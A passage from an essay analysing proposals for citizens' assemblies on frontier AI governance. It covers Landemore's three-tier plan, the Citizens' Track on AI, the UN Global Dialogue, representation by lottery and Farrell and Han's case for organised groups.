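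A citizens' assembly could also have a role at the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Austin points out that FINRA works because a government agency oversees it, whereas the new authority has no overseer. An assembly could review whether the authority had applied its standards fairly to all three companies, though it couldn't fine them as a government agency could.

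### Three tiers at different speeds

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly on AI. By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be enough time to begin with one. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she therefore proposes starting with something faster and correcting it later.

| Tier | What happens | Timing | What it adds |
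|---|---|---|---|
| AI consultation | Chatbots ask people everywhere what they want from AI, and AI models draft a text from the answers | A draft within months | Speed and numbers |
| Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with each other, with AI facilitators | Slower | Human arguments that can change the draft |
| Assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global one | Several years | A final body that can ratify, amend or replace the text |

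In the first tier, chatbots would ask what AI should do for people, what it should never do and who should govern it. Landemore wants to report the answers by region too, so that disagreements stay visible. For example, people in Western countries might put more weight on privacy and caution, while people in Africa and India might put more weight on development and control over their own data.

Only AI companies have the means to ask so many people so quickly. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, while Google's Gemini had more than 900 million and Meta AI a billion. Many people use more than one, so together the three reach between one and three billion of the world's more than eight billion people. None of the three is officially available in mainland China, where the government would decide whether local chatbots could ask the same questions. The fastest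 tier could therefore leave out most people in China, one of the two countries whose race it is supposed to help end.

Landemore cites Anthropic's public constitution and its interviews with Claude users as proof that the first tier can work. Neither project shows that AI can turn answers from many countries into a text that people in those countries accept. Meta came closer to the second tier in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

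The third tier would be expensive. If each of the 193 UN members held one national assembly at the OECD's average cost of about €1.8 million, the total would be almost €350 million, not including the global assembly. That average comes from a few assemblies in wealthy countries, so many governments could probably hold one for less, but countries that couldn't afford one would need outside funding.

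### The weaknesses Landemore admits

Landemore concedes that a text drawn from users of AI chatbots would have limited legitimacy, because those users may not represent humanity. But she notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That correction often took more than a century, however, and an AI company could train and release many models based on a flawed first draft before anyone revised it.

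The models that write the draft may also distort it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and they tended to narrow the range of moral views. Such a model might produce a "global" text that reflects the values of a small part of the world.

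Outsiders would struggle to see how a model had reached its draft. Landemore suggests having several models argue with each other, which would leave a record of the positions raised and dropped. She admits that a few companies would still control all the models, so she wants people to deliberate afterward.

### A declaration without a court

Landemore compares the resulting constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration directly, but governments and campaigners cite it, and a state that violates it can damage its reputation. She expects the constitution to gain influence in the same way over decades, though she acknowledges that countries violate the declaration daily.

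The comparison suggests that the constitution would need time and governments' votes, and it has neither. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two binding treaties that grew out of it came into force only in 1976, while Amodei worries about what a swarm of AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months. Governments helped draft the declaration and voted for it, so critics could later cite that commitment against them. A government that had never endorsed the AI constitution could say it had made no such commitment.

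Landemore adds that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential deals on chips and computing power. These penalties would change the payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions do. But governments would have to impose them, and other countries could hardly punish the United States by withholding advanced chips, since American companies design most of them.

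### From Glasgow to a permanent assembly

The only global citizens' assembly so far, the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to deliberate online. They presented a declaration at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. They had no formal role in the negotiations, and there is little evidence that they changed what governments agreed. But the assembly showed that people without a common language can deliberate together through interpreters.

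Supporters then planned a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2024, a conference at Oxford discussed how to improve on the 2021 assembly and included a workshop on AI, according to Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024). The permanent assembly's organisers hoped to launch it that September at a United Nations summit in New York. The assembly is now an organisation that also backs other projects, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have held a global assembly on AI.

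### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

The Global Citizens' Assembly supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect public deliberation with international talks. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is running the campaign for now. It follows a similar track on climate, which began at COP30, the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026). The AI campaign grew out of discussions at a summit in India, and more than 50 people joined its first planning meeting in March 2026. Citizens' Track on AI lists about 30 supporting organisations, including universities and groups from India, Uganda and Senegal.

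The campaign's main target is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations General Assembly set up by resolution. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The campaign held its own session nearby, at the United Nations' Geneva headquarters, on 8 July.

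In the campaign's white paper, Tim Davies and three colleagues ask leaders to create "docking points", places in the official process where delegates would consider the results of public deliberations. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies also asks funders to pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to global talks. No budget for a global assembly on AI appears to be public. Since the summer, organisers have held workshops to design materials that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

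This approach is cheaper than Landemore's third tier and could start without any government's permission. A docking point would be easier to check than a general promise to listen, because anyone could see whether delegates had put the citizens' results on the agenda and replied to them. By early December, the United Nations did not appear to have given the campaign a formal role.

Even with a formal role, citizens would advise a forum that can't make rules. United Nations (2026) describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share best practices. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States took part only at working level, where its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta's (2026) *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls the dialogue a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are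 shrinking. The dialogue might help countries without leading AI companies agree on a joint position, but so far it gives citizens little access to the people who could slow the AI race.

An existing assembly could also take up AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a body that would pay existing assemblies to deliberate on AI. It could, for example, ask a standing climate assembly about AI's effect on the environment. This would avoid the cost of recruiting new members, and the authority that set up the assembly might already have a duty to reply.

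### Slow assemblies and fast companies

The few citizens' assemblies for which the OECD had figures took 47 weeks on average, and a global one would also need interpreters and members from dozens of countries. By the time it reported, companies might have replaced the models it had discussed.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* says members could set limits before an emergency and review officials' conduct afterwards. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* adds that an assembly can reconvene quickly and suggests several juries could work on different subjects at once. European Union institutions have already run ten panels with about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens in total, which shows that assemblies can work across borders.

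These are good answers for an assembly that already exists. Organisers can quickly reconvene only members who have already met, so they would have to recruit and brief people before the emergency. The first global assembly will be slow whatever its supporters do, which is a reason to start it early.

Landemore's faster tier has the opposite problem, because it relies on the companies that the witness is supposed to be independent of. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that a single AI company trains the model, owns the infrastructure and can unilaterally change the rules for using it. The company could also decide which users see the consultation and how its chatbot phrases follow-up questions. Organisers could reduce this risk by having the United Nations write the questions and publishing anonymised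 answers for others to analyse. But a rival government would still have reason to doubt a text that American companies had drafted from answers they collected.

### Whose hundred people?

If a global lottery gave every person the same chance of selection, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. A country of eight million people would get a seat in roughly one assembly out of ten. Such a lottery is fair to individuals, but the American government would have to accept the judgment of a body in which Americans had 4% of the votes. If organisers gave Americans more seats to win their government's support, people elsewhere could reasonably ask why living near an AI company entitled someone to more say over the risks it creates.

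Countries also disagree about the main problem. According to Brookings, governments ranked building their own capacity first in the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. A country with hardly any advanced AI might see a worldwide slowdown as a way for the leading countries to stay ahead. A global assembly would probably want a slowdown to come with better access to safe AI, which might make an agreement fairer but would give the rivals more to argue about.

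Members from authoritarian countries may not be free to say what they think. Their governments could screen the people invited, watch the sessions or punish members afterwards. Organisers could hide members' names, let them vote in secret and recruit them without official help, though recruiting this way may be impossible in China. Leaving such countries out would protect their citizens, but the assembly could then no longer claim to represent humanity or expect the Chinese government to trust it.

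Pressure on members could change the outcome. Suppose a recommendation needs 80 of the 100 votes. If all 17 Chinese members voted as their government wished, they would need only four others to block it. With a two-thirds requirement, they would need 17 others, but a recommendation that needed fewer votes to pass would carry less weight with anyone who disagreed. The Chinese government might also have doubts about the organisers, since none of the supporters listed by the Citizens' Track appears to be Chinese.

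### Who is still there after the vote

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to the emphasis on random samples. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell introduces their alternative, which starts from groups that compete for power, such as parties, unions, churches and movements. Members of these groups share interests and stay together for years, while members of an assembly usually meet for only a few weekends. People in long-lasting groups learn to compromise because they expect to deal with each other again, and a group that loses one vote has a reason to accept the result if it might win the next.

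Farrell and Han give the example of ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and other groups in Minnesota. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some of ISAIAH's members were furious and others approved. They had met regularly for years, and after difficult discussions they stayed together. The next year, they helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. Farrell and Han also cite the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where doctors, patients and donors' families took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept.

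This is a serious problem for an assembly meant to provide assurance. If a company breaks an agreement two years after the vote, somebody has to notice, then organise a boycott or campaign against politicians who do nothing. Unlike a union with members in every district, 100 people scattered across the world can't do that. Landemore's own example supports this, since women gained the vote largely by organising for decades.

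Defenders of assemblies can reply that organised groups leave out people who don't belong to one, and that a movement's intolerance can be as bad as a company's greed. Farrell and Han accept that organised groups can damage democracy. They see a supporting role for citizens' juries and think longer-lasting assemblies would do better than brief ones. The Citizens' Track already aims to turn local communities into allies for reform, which would give an assembly's recommendations some organised support.

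The two approaches could work together if a global assembly wrote the terms of a slowdown and existing organisations promised beforehand to campaign for whatever it decided. In the United States, the unions and churches behind the Pro-Human Declaration would be obvious candidates. China's Communist Party doesn't allow independent unions or opposition movements, so the organised pressure would fall mainly on the United States.
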